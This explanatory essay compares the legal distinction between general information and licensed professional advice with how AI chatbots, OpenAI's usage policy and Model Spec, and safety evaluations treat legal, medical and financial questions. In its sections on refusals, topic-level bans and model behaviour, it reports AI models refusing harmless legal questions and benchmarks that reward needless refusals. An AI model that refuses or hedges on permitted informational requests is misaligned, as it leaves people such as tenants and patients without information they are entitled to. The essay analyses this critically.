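# Information, Advice and AI Refusals: What the Law of Professional Advice Can and Cannot Offer

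## Information, advice and refusal

In the United States, almost anyone may publish general information about money, law and medicine, but the law restricts who may advise a particular person on those subjects. A newspaper can explain how eviction works, but someone without a law licence who charges a tenant for advice on fighting an eviction may commit the offence of unauthorized practice of law. Medicine has an equivalent offence, and many investment advisers must register.

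AI chatbots do not fall clearly on either side of this line. A chatbot is open to the public, as a newspaper is, but each answer goes to one person and often draws on facts about that person. Companies that build chatbots must decide which questions their models should decline. One method is to decline or hedge whenever a question touches a sensitive subject. Another, suggested by the law of professional advice, is to consider the kind of answer and the relationship between the person giving it and the person receiving it.

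### Information and advice

Information is a statement about a subject that does not depend on who is asking. Advice is a recommendation about what a particular person should do, or a judgment about that person's case. "A tenant can contest an eviction in court" is information, while "You should contest this eviction" is advice. "Your landlord served this summons improperly" is also advice, although it contains no recommendation.

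Most advice is unregulated, so nobody needs a licence to recommend a school or a car. Regulated advice is advice that only licensed or registered people or firms may legally give. Its boundary is often vague. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 barred tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved. In *GenAI tools are making it trickier to navigate the line*, Mach (2025) pointed out that the policy does not define legal advice and that Canadian legal regulators give little more guidance.

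US court clerks must apply the distinction daily, since at least one side has no lawyer in roughly three quarters of state civil cases. Greacen (2022), in *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, counted 38 states and the District of Columbia with guidance or training based on it. Greacen, a former court administrator who proposed the clerks' rule in 1995, defines legal information as facts about the law and the legal process, and legal advice as advice about what a person should do to further their own interests. Clerks may answer "who", "what", "when", "where" and "how" questions, but not "should" or "whether" questions. They may explain a person's options and the steps each requires, but must leave the choice to the person.

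Illinois Courts' *Safe Harbor Policy* defines advice more broadly, to include guidance about an individual's rights and obligations in light of the particular facts, whether or not it ends in a recommendation. Calculating a filing deadline requires the person's own dates but involves no recommendation, and courts disagree on whether staff may do it. Greacen reports that many courts now allow it because the counting rules are confusing. Training slides from the Arkansas Judiciary's *Giving Legal Advice Versus Providing Legal Information* (2025) list the calculation as legal advice and tell staff to send the person to the law library for the rule.

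The clerks' rule was meant to keep clerks impartial, because a clerk who recommended a course of action would be helping one side of a lawsuit. Greacen saw little danger that clerks would get the law wrong, since lawyers themselves ask them to explain procedure. A chatbot that answers a tenant has no duty to be impartial between the tenant and the landlord. The clerks' rule is therefore a practical way to distinguish two kinds of answer, but its justification does not apply to chatbots, and a limit on them needs other reasons.

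Riehl, in *A profession at the crossroads*, argues that language models have made the line between information and advice virtually nonexistent, since a user can upload a statute, add some facts and get back an analysis much like a lawyer's. But a model's ability to provide both doesn't make them the same, and a company could still train a model to provide one and decline the other.

### Why the law restricts advice and leaves publication free

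The oldest reason for licensing professionals is that clients cannot judge the quality of the service themselves. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had practised medicine for about six years on a diploma that the state board of health did not accept. Justice Field wrote that anyone may need a physician, but comparatively few people can assess a physician's learning and skill, so they must rely on the licence.

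Advisers may also have interests of their own. An adviser who earns a commission when a client moves their savings has a reason to recommend the move. The law often responds by making the adviser a fiduciary, someone who must put the client's interests before their own. US retirement law generally forbids fiduciary advisers from taking pay that varies with their advice unless an exemption applies, according to *What's Old Is New Again*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Proskauer.

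Finally, someone must answer for errors. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) lists the protections that come with a licensed lawyer: malpractice liability, restitution, and a disciplinary system that can suspend the licence. An unlicensed adviser is generally not liable for malpractice, because there was never a lawyer-client relationship. Some errors, such as a missed deadline in a deportation case, cannot be repaired, whoever made them. Riehl replies that negligence, fraud and product-liability law already cover bad advice, and that any injured person can bring such a claim, whereas the ban on unlicensed practice mostly depends on prosecutors to enforce it. That is a fair answer where money can repair the harm, but damages do much less for someone who has already been deported.

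Restricting who may give legal advice also has drawbacks. In 2002 the FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, urged the American Bar Association to narrow or drop a proposed definition of law practice. The agency expected the definition to raise prices and limit choice, and knew of no evidence that competition from nonlawyers hurt consumers. Escher and colleagues, who favour enforcement, acknowledge that lawyers file more of the complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries in a year. Complaints may understate the harm, though, because a client who cannot judge advice may never learn that it was bad.

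These reasons apply weakly to publication. A reader of a general article knows that the author doesn't know them, and can compare the article with others. The author also has no client to influence. Riehl gives a positive reason to keep legal publication open, which is that the law binds everyone, so everyone must be able to find out what it is. In medical law, a Texas provision similarly leaves people free to spread information about self-care (Public.Law, *Tex. Occ. Code Section 151.054*, 1999).

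### The four tests

Four tests do most of the work of separating information from regulated advice:

- **Personalization:** does the answer fit one person's facts, needs or aims?
- **Reliance:** does the person act on the answer because they trust the speaker, in circumstances the speaker knows of or should expect?
- **Compensation:** does the adviser get any economic benefit for the advice, directly or indirectly?
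- **Regularity:** does the adviser give advice as a continuing business or relationship, and not once or by chance?

The fields use them unevenly. The Investment Advisers Act (GovInfo) covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities, "either directly or through publications or writings". A separate rule for retirement plans (eCFR) covers advisers who do not control the money themselves only if they give advice regularly, there is a mutual understanding that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions, and the advice is tailored to the plan's particular needs. The US Department of Labor (2026) restored this rule in March 2026, after two federal courts in Texas had struck down its replacement.

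The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-1001. General definition* defines the practice of law as applying legal principles and judgment to another person's circumstances or objectives when that requires a lawyer's training. Under the Texas statute on FindLaw, people practice medicine if they diagnose or treat a disease or injury, or offer to treat one, and either publicly claim to be physicians or charge for it.

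| Test | Investment advisers (federal) | Retirement-plan advice (federal) | Legal practice (Nebraska) | Medical practice (Texas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | Not in the definition | Yes | Yes | Implied by "diagnosis" and "treatment" |
| Reliance | No | Yes, as a "primary basis" for decisions | In one listed example | No |
| Compensation | Yes | Yes | In the same listed example | Yes, unless the person claims to be a physician |
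| Regularity | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The retirement rule is the narrowest of these definitions because it alone uses all four tests, and it requires every one to be met. The Advisers Act is broad enough to cover a newsletter, so Congress wrote a separate exclusion for genuine publishers. The Nebraska and Texas texts add another element, holding out, which means presenting oneself to the public as a qualified professional. Holding out can be decisive in Texas, where a person who diagnoses a friend for free and does not claim to be a doctor is outside the definition.

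### Refusals, partial answers, disclaimers and referrals

An AI system refuses when it declines to give some or all of what the user asked for, even if it offers something else. An outright refusal gives none of it, while a partial answer gives only some. A disclaimer states that the speaker is not a professional or that the answer is not professional advice, and a referral sends the user to a professional or a service. Neither is a refusal in itself, because both can accompany a complete answer.

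A model's description of its own answer is a poor guide to whether the user received information, advice or a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,200 responses to harmful requests by what each one delivered, because some responses state a refusal and then answer anyway. It also distinguished offering an alternative from supplying one. For a tenant with a court date, "I can suggest some resources" is much less useful than the address of a legal aid office.

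Users mind partial answers less than flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate responses to questions that could have harmless or harmful motives, and partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half. But those partial answers were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. That matters little to a user who wants a joke or some trivia, but a tenant who mistakes an incomplete account of a court procedure for a complete one could lose a home. A partial answer about law, money or medicine therefore has to state what it leaves out.

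Two audits from 2026 show that AI models often recommend a professional without adding a disclaimer or refusing to give advice. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), which covers 41 models and 35,055 answers about mental health treatment, 85% of answers recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. Escher and colleagues gave 23 models legal problems drawn from 65 court cases. Referrals appeared in 81.0% of responses, or 61.5% counting only firm ones such as "you should contact an attorney". What courts would treat as unlicensed legal practice appeared in 58.4%, so at least 39% of responses must have contained both the advice and a referral.

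A topic-level ban is a rule that makes a model refuse or hedge on any question about a given subject. Training can produce much the same effect without a written rule. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports that four small open-weight models refused harmless questions in legally relevant categories more often when the prompt began with a claim of official authority, although that claim made the questions no more dangerous.

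AI developers can also use more specific rules. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, treats personalized legal advice as a violation but permits general explanations of the law, including how to file court papers. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models answer people seeking information, uses a similar distinction to decide when a model should warn. It marks a model down for giving personalized high-stakes guidance without a disclaimer or referral, but expects no disclaimer in an answer to "What is a mortgage?".

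### Ana, Ben and Cara

Three invented people make the choices easier to compare. Ana is 58 and must decide whether to move $180,000 out of a former employer's retirement plan. Ben is a tenant who has received an eviction summons. Cara takes a blood-pressure drug and feels dizzy when she stands. Each can ask a chatbot four versions of their question.

| Version | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
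| General explanation | How does moving money out of a former employer's plan work? | What happens after a tenant receives an eviction summons? | Why can blood-pressure drugs make people dizzy when they stand up? |
| Usual practice | What do people my age usually do with an old plan? | What do tenants in my position usually do, and how does it turn out? | What do people on these drugs usually do about dizziness? |
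| Comparison on the facts | I am 58 and have $180,000 in the plan. How do leaving it and moving it compare for me? | Here is my summons. How do contesting it, negotiating and moving out compare for me? | I take this drug and get dizzy when I stand. How do waiting, calling my doctor and skipping a dose compare for me? |
| Recommendation | Tell me what to do with the money. | Tell me what to do about the summons. | Tell me what to do about the drug. |

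At which version, if any, should a model stop, and why? A ban on the whole topic would deny all three people even the general explanation, which every definition above counts as information. By the lawyers' account, describing usual practice is nearly as safe. Greacen cites a 2015 plan from the National Center for State Courts for an online portal that would tell people without lawyers what usually happens on each path through a case. The plan's author thought this raised no legal-advice problem because the portal would not recommend a path.

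The definitions differ on whether an answer may compare a person's options using the facts of their case. Greacen's basic definition would let Ben see his options side by side, as long as nobody picks one for him. The Illinois definition would not let the answer address Ben's own rights. Cara's case becomes difficult sooner, because comparing her options requires judging what is making her dizzy, which is close to a diagnosis.

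A recommendation is advice by any definition, but it is not always regulated advice. A Labor Department bulletin, available on FindLaw, applies the retirement rule's tests to advice for individual plan members like Ana. A single recommendation to move her savings, with no continuing relationship, would fail the requirement that advice be given on a regular basis, even though she could lose as much from one bad recommendation as from a series of them.

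## What AI companies' rules say and what their models do

AI companies limit professional advice through two kinds of document. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model, and they can lose access if they break it. A model specification describes how the model should respond. OpenAI divides its own rules this way and describes the two documents as complementary in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A company can therefore forbid a use that its model will still carry out on request. In autumn 2025 some lawyers and social-media users missed this difference and announced that ChatGPT had stopped giving legal and medical advice.

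### OpenAI's usage policy from 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 OpenAI combined its rules on use cases and content in a single policy and added more specific guidance for industries it considered high-risk, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). The 2023 wording barred customers from using the models to tell someone they had a health condition. Compliance depended on the content of the answer, so a chatbot that told Cara she had low blood pressure would have broken the rule whether a hospital or a hobbyist ran the chatbot.

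OpenAI's policy of 29 October 2025 barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved, and gave legal and medical advice as examples. The betting platform Kalshi then posted that "ChatGPT will no longer provide health or legal advice". Kalshi later deleted the post, and Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, called the claim untrue, according to techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*. ChatGPT continued to draft contracts on request, as a reporter noted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). Older versions of the policy carried similar warnings, and OpenAI said it wanted to apply one set of policies to all its products, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

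The wording changed again on 20 November 2026. Under the new wording, customers may not build or offer AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials, a rule that resembles the laws against falsely claiming to hold a licence.

| Policy | What it bars | What decides whether a use breaks it |
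|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Telling someone that they have a health condition | The content of the answer |
| October 2025 | Providing tailored advice that requires a licence | The content, and whether a professional takes part |
| November 2026 | Building or offering tools that give others such advice; claiming credentials for the AI | Who offers the tool, to whom, what advice it gives, and whether a professional takes part |

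Content still matters in the newest version, because a tool that only explains how eviction works gives no tailored advice. But the rule now also depends on whether someone is offering a tool to others. Ben can paste his summons into ChatGPT and ask whether to contest it, because he is not offering a tool to anyone. A tenants' group that built a website on the same model to answer that question for visitors would need a lawyer's involvement, even if it charged nothing.

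OpenAI did not present this as a major change. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses" but does not mention licensed advice by name. These requirements include a separate ban on automating consequential actions without human review in areas such as finance, housing, law and medicine. A model may therefore compare Ana's retirement options, but a customer may not set up an agent to move her $180,000 without a person checking the transaction.

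The licensed-advice rule creates two difficulties for operators, the businesses that build products on another company's model and set its instructions. Whether advice requires a licence depends on local law, so an operator with users in several states would have to check several definitions. OpenAI also does not define "appropriate involvement". It could mean that a lawyer approves every answer or that a lawyer reviews the tool once before launch, and these would cost very different amounts.

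The policy binds OpenAI's customers but not OpenAI itself. ChatGPT can compare Ben's options on his facts, while a start-up that sold the same comparison to tenants under its own name would need a lawyer. People probably trust a product sold for eviction cases more than a general assistant, which is one justification for the difference, but a tenant who follows a wrong answer from either can lose a home.

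Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government in 2025 saw the policy mainly as protection against lawsuits. Brenda Leong, of the law firm ZwillGen, said OpenAI meant to shift as much responsibility as possible to users. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, explained that a malpractice claim requires some kind of contract to give legal advice, so a company that denies giving any is harder to sue. Oliver Roberts, of Holtzman Vogel, was unsure whether the wording would work as a defence, but thought OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking its terms. He expected the policy to hurt people without lawyers most, since they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway.

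The November 2026 wording appears to weaken the idea of a countersuit, at least against someone in Ben's position. It leaves the risk with businesses that sell specialized tools, and these businesses are better able than a tenant to read the policy and hire a professional.

### The Model Spec's section on regulated advice

The Model Spec, rather than the usage policy, is the relevant document for what ChatGPT writes to Ben. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025 has a section headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice". It says that on sensitive or important topics, including law, medicine and money, the model should give the user information but stop short of "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". The model should also add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to seek qualified help where appropriate, or both.

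The Spec's section on regulated advice is a default. An operator can replace it with an explicit instruction, but a user cannot. The Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. Only OpenAI can set rules at the top two levels. This section is at the third level, which the Spec calls "developer", its word for an operator. A hospital could therefore instruct the model to name likely diagnoses for its doctors. If the hospital offered the same tool to patients, the usage policy would require a licensed professional to take part. Cara, using ChatGPT at home, would get the default even if she asked for a straight answer.

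In one of two worked examples of the default, a user asks whether to buy stock in an invented company, Acme. The model violates the default if it replies only that it is not a licensed adviser and cannot say, and that investing depends on goals, timeline and risk tolerance. In the approved reply, the model also declines to give direct financial advice, but it says that broad index funds serve most people's goals better than individual stocks, suggests a licensed professional, and offers to find analyst reports and set out the case for and against Acme.

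In the other example, a user gets dizzy and cannot see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. Answering "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a violation. The approved reply explains that dizziness has many causes and that dizziness on standing is typically orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure that dehydration and certain medications can cause. It suggests standing up slowly and lists the signs that call for a doctor.

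The approved and forbidden replies name the same condition, while differing in whether they present it as the usual explanation or as a fact about the user. The approved reply's wording matters because the usual explanation may be wrong for this person, and a user who knows of other causes has a reason to get checked. But none of the legal definitions in the previous section depends on how certain an answer sounds. An answer that tentatively compared Ben's options using the facts in his summons would satisfy the Spec and could still be legal advice under the Illinois definition.

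The Acme reply raises a similar problem. The sentence about index funds is general, so it counts as information, but it also works as a mild recommendation against buying when the user has asked "should I buy Acme stock?" A model can steer a user by choosing general statements that fit the question, and a rule against definitive advice does little to prevent that.

Ana, Ben and Cara can ask four versions of each question. The 2025 Spec permits the general explanation and the account of usual practice. It also seems to permit a comparison on the person's facts, since the approved Acme reply offers to help the user think through the decision. It rules out a definitive recommendation unless an operator has allowed one. This is close to the court clerks' rule, which also leaves the choice to the person.

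Mental health has its own section, which tells the model to avoid diagnosing or recommending specific treatments or medication. That section sits one level lower, so a user can override it with an explicit instruction. The general limit on definitive medical advice would still apply, so the model has to work out how much the user's instruction allows.

OpenAI sets these limits partly to protect users and partly to protect itself. The Spec lists incorrect medication dosages as an example of an error that could cause harm, and recommends that the model express uncertainty and give people what they need to decide for themselves. It also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of the company's three goals. A disclaimer serves the company's interest more reliably than the user's, because it can help in a lawsuit even if the user ignores it.

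### The 2026 revision and other companies' approaches

OpenAI reorganized the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: following what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and taking care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions adjusted defaults but no change to the treatment of regulated advice. Two of the values are relevant to such advice. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which favours showing Ben his options. Taking care includes following relevant professional norms, which could favour leaving the judgment to a lawyer.

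The five values alone do not determine which consideration should prevail, and Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary comparing the old and new texts, that they often conflict. Mowshowitz finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, and criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers that teach little about difficult cases. The 2025 examples on advice have the same weakness, since a flat diagnosis from one symptom is plainly too confident and a bare refusal is unhelpful. A harder example would give the model a summons with a visible defect and ask whether the tenant should raise the defect in court.

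Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Outsiders can check whether a model follows a rule of action because they can point to a particular sentence that breaks it. A model that relies on character has to judge what a conscientious adviser would do, which may work better when the facts are unusual but gives outsiders less to check. The companies are more alike on liability. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use disclaimers about legal advice to protect themselves from claims.

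### How evaluations score advice

Developers also draw the line between information and advice in evaluations, the tests they use to score models. Evaluations can influence a model as much as published rules do, because developers train models to score well on them. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, treats specialized advice as acceptable if it includes a disclaimer. Under WildSEEK, guidance needs a disclaimer or referral only when it is personalized and the stakes are high.

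Suppose Ben asks a chatbot to tell him what to do about his summons. Judged only on how it handles advice, the same answer can get different results:

| Answer | OpenAI's 2025 Spec | AILuminate | WildSEEK |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Contest it." | Violation | Fails | Marked down |
| "Contest it, but I am not a lawyer." | Violation, unless the operator allows it | Passes | Not marked down |
| A comparison of his options, with a disclaimer and the number of a legal aid office | Complies | Passes | Not marked down |
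| "I am not a lawyer and cannot advise you." | Violation | Passes | Not marked down |

A test that penalizes only advice without a disclaimer cannot detect a needless refusal, because a refusal contains no advice. A developer who trained a model using only this test would have no reason to prefer a useful comparison to a flat refusal. The test would also reward adding a stock disclaimer to every answer, even though this does not make a recommendation more accurate. As written, the Spec avoids both problems, but someone has to judge whether an answer is "definitive", which is harder than checking for a disclaimer.

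OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved across successive models, and that a small part of the improvement comes from scoring older models against newer rules. A broad test with few examples for each statement can show a general trend, but not how often a model gives definitive advice to tenants.

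### What models do in practice

*Curbside Chatbots*, the November 2026 audit of answers about mental health treatment, found referrals in 85% of answers and disclaimers in 11%. A rule like OpenAI's accepts either one, so the low disclaimer rate would not by itself breach it. Between 4% (about 1,400 answers) and 15% had neither, depending on how many had both.

The rates also varied with who seemed to be asking. Some variation is reasonable, since a psychiatrist does not need to be told to consult one. But a model has to guess who is asking from a few words, and if it guesses wrong, it could leave the referral out of an answer to a patient.

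These figures describe only the text of the answers. ChatGPT separately displays a general notice asking users to check important facts, which a count of disclaimers in answers would miss. The count also wouldn't measure whether anyone reads the notice or how disclaimers affect users' reliance on the answers.

The models audited by Escher and colleagues did not treat law as a forbidden topic. The audit found that 58.4% of responses amounted to unlicensed practice, which means they contained legal advice and were not outright refusals. At most 41.6% of responses were therefore outright refusals, and the true figure may be much lower.

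Some models react to the topic, or to words associated with it. The four small models in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* did so when a prompt claimed official authority. Those results are weak evidence about how ChatGPT or Claude behaves, but they show how a model can treat legal language as a sign of danger when the question is harmless.

A written rule cannot guarantee that a model will avoid this kind of behaviour. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully match the Spec: training can lag behind a revision, can teach unintended behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. If training rewards caution about diagnoses, for instance, the model might learn to be cautious about anything medical, which would amount to a topic-level ban that nobody at the company had written.

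### The case for and against topic-level bans

The main advantage of a topic-level ban is predictability. Anyone can check whether a model discussed medication, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether it gave "definitive" advice. With a ban, the company also doesn't have to apply a different definition of legal practice in each state, and an operator can explain the ban to users in one sentence.

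OpenAI's arguments for explicit rules give a ban some further support. OpenAI argues that specific policies reduce variation between similar prompts and make up for a model's limited intelligence and limited knowledge of the situation. The company thinks limited intelligence needs less compensation as models improve. But even a very capable model may not know whether Ben already has a lawyer, whether the summons he uploaded is complete, or whether Cara has another illness. Where a missing fact could reverse the answer, a simple rule can prevent a confident mistake.

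These arguments are strongest for products with a narrow purpose. A shop loses little if its customer-service chatbot declines to discuss blood-pressure drugs, and users can easily ask elsewhere. OpenAI gives operators wide freedom to impose such limits, reasoning that businesses with overly restrictive products will lose customers. That reasoning applies less well to a tenant who can use only one free service, or who does not know that another chatbot would have answered.

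A ban does much more harm when it applies to a general assistant. It withholds explanations that anyone may legally publish from people who may have no other adviser. A ban on medical topics would also conflict with OpenAI's commitment that ChatGPT users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Cara would not learn that standing up slowly may help, or which symptoms mean she should see a doctor.

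A ban can also be harder to apply than it looks, because a question can involve more than one topic. A question about paying rent during an eviction case concerns both money and law, and one about dizziness at work could concern medicine, employment or both. Someone has to decide where each topic begins, and a model applying that decision may react to the words in a question instead of the risk involved. Ben might get an answer if he asked how to reply to a letter from his landlord, but a refusal if he used the word "summons".

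A company can keep much of the predictability of a topic ban without imposing one. It can require a model to always explain the subject and the available options, and apply a stricter rule only to judgments about the individual. Reviewers would still disagree about some comparisons and recommendations, but either way the model would explain to Ben what happens after a summons arrives.

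## General publication and personal advice in investment law

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 excludes genuine publishers from its broad definition of an investment adviser. Courts have had to decide how far a publisher can tailor its product to each reader before it loses that exclusion, and chatbots raise much the same question.

### The definition and the publisher's exclusion

Section 202(a)(11) of the Act describes two kinds of investment adviser, both of whom must receive compensation. One is in the business of advising others, directly or in writing, on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The other issues analyses or reports about securities as part of a regular business. Because the advice must concern securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, the definition excludes a chatbot that helps someone draw up a household budget. It could cover a chatbot that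 assesses whether a fund is overpriced, if the chatbot's maker meets the compensation and business requirements.

The U.S. Code (2015) then excludes brokers whose advice is incidental to their trading business and who get no special pay for it, as well as people who advise only on US government securities. The publisher's exclusion covers any "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or "business or financial publication of general and regular ...". It does not mention personalization; the Supreme Court made that part of the test in a case about a newsletter.

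### *Lowe v. SEC*

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company and had been convicted of taking a client's money, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud on a client, and stealing from a bank. In 1981 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, revoked the company's registration and barred Lowe from working with any investment adviser. Lowe kept publishing newsletters, and the main one, which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, recommended particular stocks to buy, sell or hold. The SEC sued to stop publication. An appeals court agreed that Lowe could not sell such recommendations, just as a disbarred lawyer could not sell legal advice.

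In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision. Five justices held that the publisher's exclusion covered the newsletters, and three others agreed with the result on free-speech grounds. The majority accepted that Lowe met the basic definition because he sold reports on securities as a regular business, so the case depended on the exclusion. To interpret it, the majority looked at the Act's legislative history. Investment advisers had told Congress that they worked in a close personal relationship with each client, and one had called the work "tailor-made". An early bill excluded only newspapers and news magazines, but the final Act also excluded business and financial publications. The majority concluded that Congress meant to regulate personalized advice and, out of concern for press freedom, to exempt impersonal publishing from licensing.

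The exclusion has two conditions. The publication must be bona fide, or genuine, which the Supreme Court took to mean disinterested commentary and not promotion by someone with a stake in the stock. Lowe's convictions did not matter to this condition because "bona fide" describes the publication, not the publisher. The publication must also have general and regular circulation, which means that it goes to the public and its publisher does not time issues to particular market events. Lowe had advertised two issues a month and produced eight in 15 months, but the majority considered this regular enough because nothing linked the dates to market events.

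The majority inferred a third requirement from the Act's purpose, which was that the communications must stay impersonal. Lowe's newsletters recommended particular stocks but did not tailor them to any reader's portfolio or needs. The majority also gave weight to the lack of proof from the SEC that Lowe controlled subscribers' money or discussed investments with them individually. The trial court had barred Lowe from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and Lowe did not contest the ban on a telephone hotline for personal advice.

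Under *Lowe*, a publisher without a licence may tell thousands of readers to buy a named stock, because the case limits only how closely advice fits one person. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec instead limits how definite an answer is.

The Supreme Court justified the distinction on the ground that personal communications carry dangers of fraud, deception and overreaching that publications sold on an open market do not. Thousands of people read the same newsletter, so some may notice if it is wrong or slanted. A chatbot's answer to Ana is private and lacks this protection. But outsiders can put the same question to a chatbot thousands of times with different invented clients, which they could hardly do with a human adviser. Regular testing of this kind could replace some of the scrutiny that a newsletter gets from its readers.

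The SEC had suggested that an adviser might regularly send several clients the same advice without tailoring it to any of them. Lowe had not done this, so the majority left open whether the exclusion would cover it, a question that matters for chatbots.

### When a publisher customizes its product

The website Seeking Alpha publishes articles and stock ratings such as "Strong Buy" and "Hold", and has more than 200,000 paying subscribers. Subscribers can link their brokerage accounts to the site and receive alerts when the ratings of their stocks change. The site also warns them about holdings it considers likely to perform badly, and lets them search for stocks that meet their criteria. Two subscribers sued to get their fees back, arguing that these features made the site an unregistered investment adviser.

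Judge Victor Marrero of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc.* (2024). He reasoned that the site's features only filter content that any subscriber could find by looking for it or by setting up the same alert. A general rating does not become personal because it matches someone's portfolio. The subscribers had not alleged that the site created any article, rating, recommendation or warning specifically for them and delivered it only to them.

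The subscribers also argued that a site that updates its ratings day and night as news breaks has no regular circulation. Marrero answered that such a site's circulation is regular in the ordinary sense because readers can count on it to respond to news whenever it comes. Requiring fixed intervals would deny the exclusion to virtually every modern financial news organization.

Two earlier cases, which Marrero distinguished, show how a publisher can lose the exclusion. In a 2006 proceeding, the SEC found that the newsletter publisher Weiss Research had sent trading instructions directly to some subscribers' brokers for automatic execution, which gave Weiss effective control over those subscribers' trades. Weiss had also communicated with them personally about investments. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), the SEC accused a website operator of promoting stocks while hiding a financial interest in them.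 Operating online was not itself the problem, and a comment on a state securities bill, published by the Maine Legislature, likewise accepts that a website can qualify for the exclusion if it is genuine and of general and regular circulation.

*Lingley* is one trial judge's ruling on a complaint, and other courts do not have to follow it. Marrero gave the subscribers 30 days to file a new complaint, but Law360's case page, *Lingley et al v. Seeking Alpha Inc*, lists no appeal and no coverage after the dismissal. The law firm Katten, in *Judge dismisses case against Seeking Alpha*, finds the ruling reassuring for sites with customizable features but warns that automatic trading and model portfolios could still count as personal advice.

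Marrero's reasoning would protect some of a chatbot's answers to Ana better than others. US tax law generally imposes a 10% penalty on early withdrawals from retirement savings, but people who leave a job in or after the year they turn 55 can usually withdraw from that employer's plan without it. If they move the money to an individual retirement account, they usually have to wait until they are 59½ to avoid the penalty. A chatbot that explains this rule to Ana because she is 58 has selected general content that fits her, much as a Seeking Alpha alert does. If it tells her to leave her $180,000 where it is because she may need some of it next year, it has written advice for her alone.

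A chatbot writes even its general explanations at Ana's request, which makes the publisher's exclusion harder to apply. Its maker could reply that anyone who asked the same question would get much the same answer, just as any Seeking Alpha subscriber can set up the same alert. That reply is good for "How does moving money out of a former employer's plan work?" but weak for a long conversation about Ana's income, debts and plans, since nobody else would type the same things. The "general circulation" requirement is harder still to satisfy, because only Ana reads her answer, even though the public can use the chatbot. The purpose of the exclusion therefore extends to a chatbot's general explanations, but its wording is a poor fit for individual answers.

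### Rules that define personal advice directly

Regulators of retirement savings in the United States, and of financial advice generally in Britain and Australia, have written rules about personal advice itself. Under these rules, a court does not have to decide whether something is a publication.

#### The Labor Department's four kinds of education

The US Labor Department's 1996 bulletin on retirement plans describes four kinds of investment education that do not count as advice. The first two are information about the plan, such as its fees and the effects of early withdrawals, and general financial information, such as how diversification works. An employer can also provide asset allocation models, which show how an imaginary worker of a given age and risk tolerance might divide savings among shares, bonds and cash. The fourth kind is interactive questionnaires, worksheets and software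 that let workers enter their own details, estimate what they will need in retirement and see how different choices affect it.

Models and interactive tools must rest on generally accepted investment theories, disclose their important assumptions, and include a notice that workers should take their other savings into account. An interactive tool's results must also follow objectively from what the worker enters. Material that misses one of these conditions is not automatically advice, because the bulletin sets out safe categories and does not fully define advice.

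The fourth category shows that using a person's facts does not always turn education into advice. Thirty years ago, the department let software process a worker's age and savings if the worker could see how it produced the results. A chatbot could do the same by running a standard calculator and listing the assumptions. An unexplained opinion based on the same facts would not qualify, because Ana could not tell how the chatbot had reached it.

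#### Britain's personal recommendation and targeted support

In Britain the test depends partly on who is speaking. For a firm authorized by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), regulated investment advice generally means a personal recommendation. A firm makes one when it recommends a particular investment to someone and either presents it as suitable for that person or bases the recommendation on that person's circumstances. A recommendation made only to the public does not count.

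Speakers without authorization face a wider test, which covers advice on the merits of a particular investment even if it is not tailored to anyone. British law excludes periodicals and news services unless their main purpose is to advise on particular investments or lead people to buy them. Lowe's newsletter might well have failed to qualify for this exclusion. The wider test does not cover general advice that names no particular investment, such as a view that shares usually suit long-term savers better than cash.

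Since 6 April 2026, authorized British firms have been able to offer targeted support, which falls between general guidance and a personal recommendation. A firm defines a group of consumers with shared needs, checks that a customer belongs to it, and makes a suggestion designed for the whole group. *Targeted support*, by the law firm CMS, describes these as one-off, "ready-made suggestions". For example, a firm might suggest that customers with most of their long-term savings in cash consider a particular fund.

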